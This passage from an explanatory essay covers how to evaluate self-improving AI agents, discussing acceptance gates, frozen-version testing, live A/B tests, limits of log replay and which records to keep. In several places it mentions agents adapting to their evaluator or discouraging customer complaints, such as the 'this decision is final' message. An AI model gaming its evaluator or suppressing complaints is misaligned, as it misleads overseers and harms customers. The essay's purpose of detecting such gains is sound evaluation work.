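*PACE* (2026) describes a gate that allows such repeated checks. It uses a running total much like the one Li used to detect a changed judge. The total starts at 1, and the current and proposed versions attempt the same tasks. As Hu and Tang describe the published rule, the total changes only on tasks where the results differ. It rises by half if only the proposed version solves the task and falls by half if only the current version does.

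If the proposed version is no better than the current one, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every task and accept the change as soon as the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

The bet is too large for modest improvements. The total tends to grow only if the proposed version wins more than about 63% of the tasks where the results differ. A version that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but the gate would fail to accept it more than half the time, no matter how long the test ran.

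*PACE* reports no false acceptances across the settings in its main sensitivity test. When the gain was obvious, a paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well. The 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each decision, so a loop that tests 100 useless changes could still accept up to five of them on average.

The guarantee also assumes that the team chose the proposed version before seeing its results and tests it on fresh tasks. As Hu and Tang point out, these assumptions fail if the team first picks the best of four versions or reuses the tasks in later rounds. *PACE* argues that testing each decision separately limits the damage from reuse in practice, but that is an empirical claim, not part of the guarantee.

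Stricter gates didn't improve whole runs in Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, which compared accepting the highest score with a conventional paired test, a gate calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that confirmed each winner on a separate half of the items. With 16 items, the paired test missed 7.4 points of real gain on question classification with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The test was hard to pass with so few items because a change needed at least five wins if it had no losses and seven if it had one.

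Wang and colleagues found that a stricter gate can also discard versions that would have been useful later. In all four groups they tested, the agent with the highest score wasn't the best starting point for further improvement. Whether a strict gate is worthwhile depends on whether accepting a bad change or rejecting a good one would do more harm. The shop might accept a new greeting on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before changing who gets a refund.

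Sengupta's design limits errors across the run by giving all the decisions one shared error budget. He treats the claim that the underlying theorems hold in a closed loop as an open conjecture. He also left the gate for harness changes out of his live coding runs because it took too long, so the extra tasks his system solved aren't evidence that this gate works.

### Measuring without teaching

A team can follow an agent's progress without giving it more feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as optimising software or proving theorems. The agent works in one isolated environment, and the hidden tests are in another. The agent can submit its work for feedback, but the system also scores snapshots of the work at fixed intervals and never shows the agent those results.

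The snapshots show progress between submissions, but they don't fully separate measurement from learning, because the hidden judge that scores them also gives the agent feedback on its submissions. An agent could still adapt to that judge. EdgeBench's main curves plot the best score so far, so they can't fall when the agent gets worse, and if the scores are noisy, they favour lucky snapshots. Testing a learning loop requires a curve of each version's current score, from tests that never give the agent feedback.

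*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested successive versions of agents on a fixed set of unseen tasks, with no further learning during the test. The agents solved some of the tasks they had originally failed, but their gains on the unseen tasks were limited, and some agents got worse.

The measurement should also include tasks that didn't supply feedback. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents blocks of 50 tasks from one area at a time and tested frozen versions of the agents on every area. In one sequence, GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt after a block of simulated science experiments. The agent's accuracy on software-tool tasks then fell from 79.2% to 73.7%, before it had received any feedback from them.

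Later learning can also undo earlier gains. In another sequence, GEPA first learned from requests with missing details, where the agent had to ask a question, and accuracy on those tasks rose by 15.5 points. It then learned from complete requests, where needless questions counted against it, and accuracy on the first tasks fell by 13.0 points. Chen and colleagues used one model and 50 held-out tasks in each of these tool-use groups, with eight attempts per task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

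An average can hide such losses. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a banking agent's success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points. In eight attempts at each task, the new version solved 13 tasks that the original never solved, but it never solved ten that the original had solved at least once. Some of this turnover is chance. An agent with a constant 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts only 57% of the time, so a task can easily appear gained or lost when nothing has changed.

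### Testing with real users

A live A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one and compares the results. *AgentX* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used such tests to evaluate changes to its recommendation software that agents had proposed and written. A change could be rejected because of its effect on protected measures, even if its main result was good. Over three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for launch, which Kuaishou credits with a 0.561% increase in the time people spent in the app.

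Ten successes from 374 ideas would be weak evidence on their own. If every idea were worthless and each went through a test with a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a gain, about nine would pass. Human review and technical checks filtered the ideas before testing, so the expected number of false successes would be lower. A second live test of the ten winners would give a fairer estimate of their combined effect.

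Those A/B tests compare recommendation software, not versions of the agents that wrote it. Kuaishou also reports that each agent worker's output doubled every week because of self-evolution. To test that claim, the company would need to give similar work to the evolved agents and to frozen copies of the originals.

The refund shop could run its own live test by assigning each customer to either an agent that keeps learning or a frozen one. Assigning by customer rather than by ticket keeps the same person from dealing with both agents. The frozen agent must not read the learning agent's store of lessons, or it will benefit from them too. The shop should have someone check a random sample of decisions from both groups rather than rely on customers' silence, because one agent may simply be better at discouraging complaints.

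### What old logs can't reveal

To estimate what one experience contributed with less effort than a new test, a team might delete it from an old log, rerun the learning procedure on the rest and compare the final agents. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this kind of replay can't in general recover the experience's effect when learning also influences which data the agent collects next.

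Suppose the refund agent offers a replacement on Monday, the customer accepts, and the agent learns to offer replacements. On Tuesday it offers another one, which also succeeds. Deleting Monday's ticket and replaying the log can understate Monday's effect, because the agent still learns from Tuesday's success. Without Monday's lesson, the agent might have offered Tuesday's customer store credit instead. The log doesn't record how that customer would have responded to store credit, so no analysis of the log alone can show whether the offer would have succeeded.

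Rege shows that the true effect of an experience is the average replay effect plus a correction for how the altered agent would have changed the later data. He proves that an analyst can't, in general, determine this correction even from knowing how likely every possible continuation of the original run was and what the agent would have learned from each. In one of his examples, the replay effect and the true effect have opposite signs, so replay would make a harmful experience look helpful, or a helpful one look harmful.

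Logs are enough in one case, when the agent affects later data only by choosing actions with known probabilities. Suppose the agent offered store credit on 20% of tickets and a replacement on the rest, but would have offered store credit on 60% without Monday's lesson. To estimate the results without the lesson, the analyst can count each store-credit ticket three times (60 ÷ 20) and each replacement ticket as half a ticket (40 ÷ 80). This works only if the agent with the lesson had some chance of choosing every action it might have chosen without the lesson.

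The reweighting fails if learning also changes, in some unknown way, which customers write in or how the outcomes arise. The "this decision is final" message causes such a change by discouraging complaints. In that case, the shop would have to run copies of the loop with and without the experience. If it only wants to know whether a stored rule helps now, it can withhold the rule from a random share of new tickets.

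### When a cheaper check is enough

A full test of five versions with 4,400 tickets each would require 22,000 tickets. At an invented cost of $2 per reviewed decision, the reviews alone would cost $44,000. The shop could start by comparing the learned rules with the original prompt, and add the other controls only if the rules seem to help.

Counting how often the agent opens a rule is easy and can settle some claims immediately. If the agent opened a rule on 2% of tickets, the rule's content can't have raised the overall success rate by 5 points. Claims of large improvements are also easy to test, since detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 95 tickets per version.

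Hu and Tang recommend scoring the original and final versions on items that the loop never used for selection. With 64 items, this check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's main evaluation budget. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A check of that size can expose a false gain of 20 points but can't confirm a real gain of 3.

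A quick check is reasonable when a change is easy to reverse and its failures are visible, as with the wording of a greeting. The shop needs the fuller test when a mistake would cost customers money, when the agent can influence the evaluator, or when the shop wants to claim that the loop itself works.

All of these checks depend on records that a team can't reconstruct later. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods, published how many answers were drawn, correct and cut short for every problem and version, along with the tokens and cost. Anyone can recompute its results from those counts. The complete answers take up about 15 GB and are needed only to regrade the work with a different evaluator. A team whose evaluator may change should keep the complete answers too, since crossed scoring and anchor sets both require saved outputs.

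| Fault | Observation that would reveal it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Trusted reviewers overturn recorded outcomes | Outcome, trusted verdict and evaluator version |
| Missing labels | A random sample of unlabelled tasks has a different success rate | Label coverage for each agent version and type of task |
| Changed evaluator | Old outputs get different scores | Evaluator version and saved outputs |
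| Agent adapted to the evaluator | Scores rise, but trusted verdicts on recent work don't | Both verdicts, with dates and agent versions |
| Unused artifact | The agent doesn't open it on tasks that need it | Availability, relevance and invocation for each task |
| Ignored artifact | The agent acts the same way with a placebo | Artifact text, invocation and actions |
| Extra computation | A control with the same budget does equally well | Attempts, tokens and cost |
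| Lucky selection | The lead shrinks on unused tasks | Scores of every version tried, including rejected ones |
| Harm to other tasks | Success falls on tasks that gave no feedback | Outcome for each type of task |
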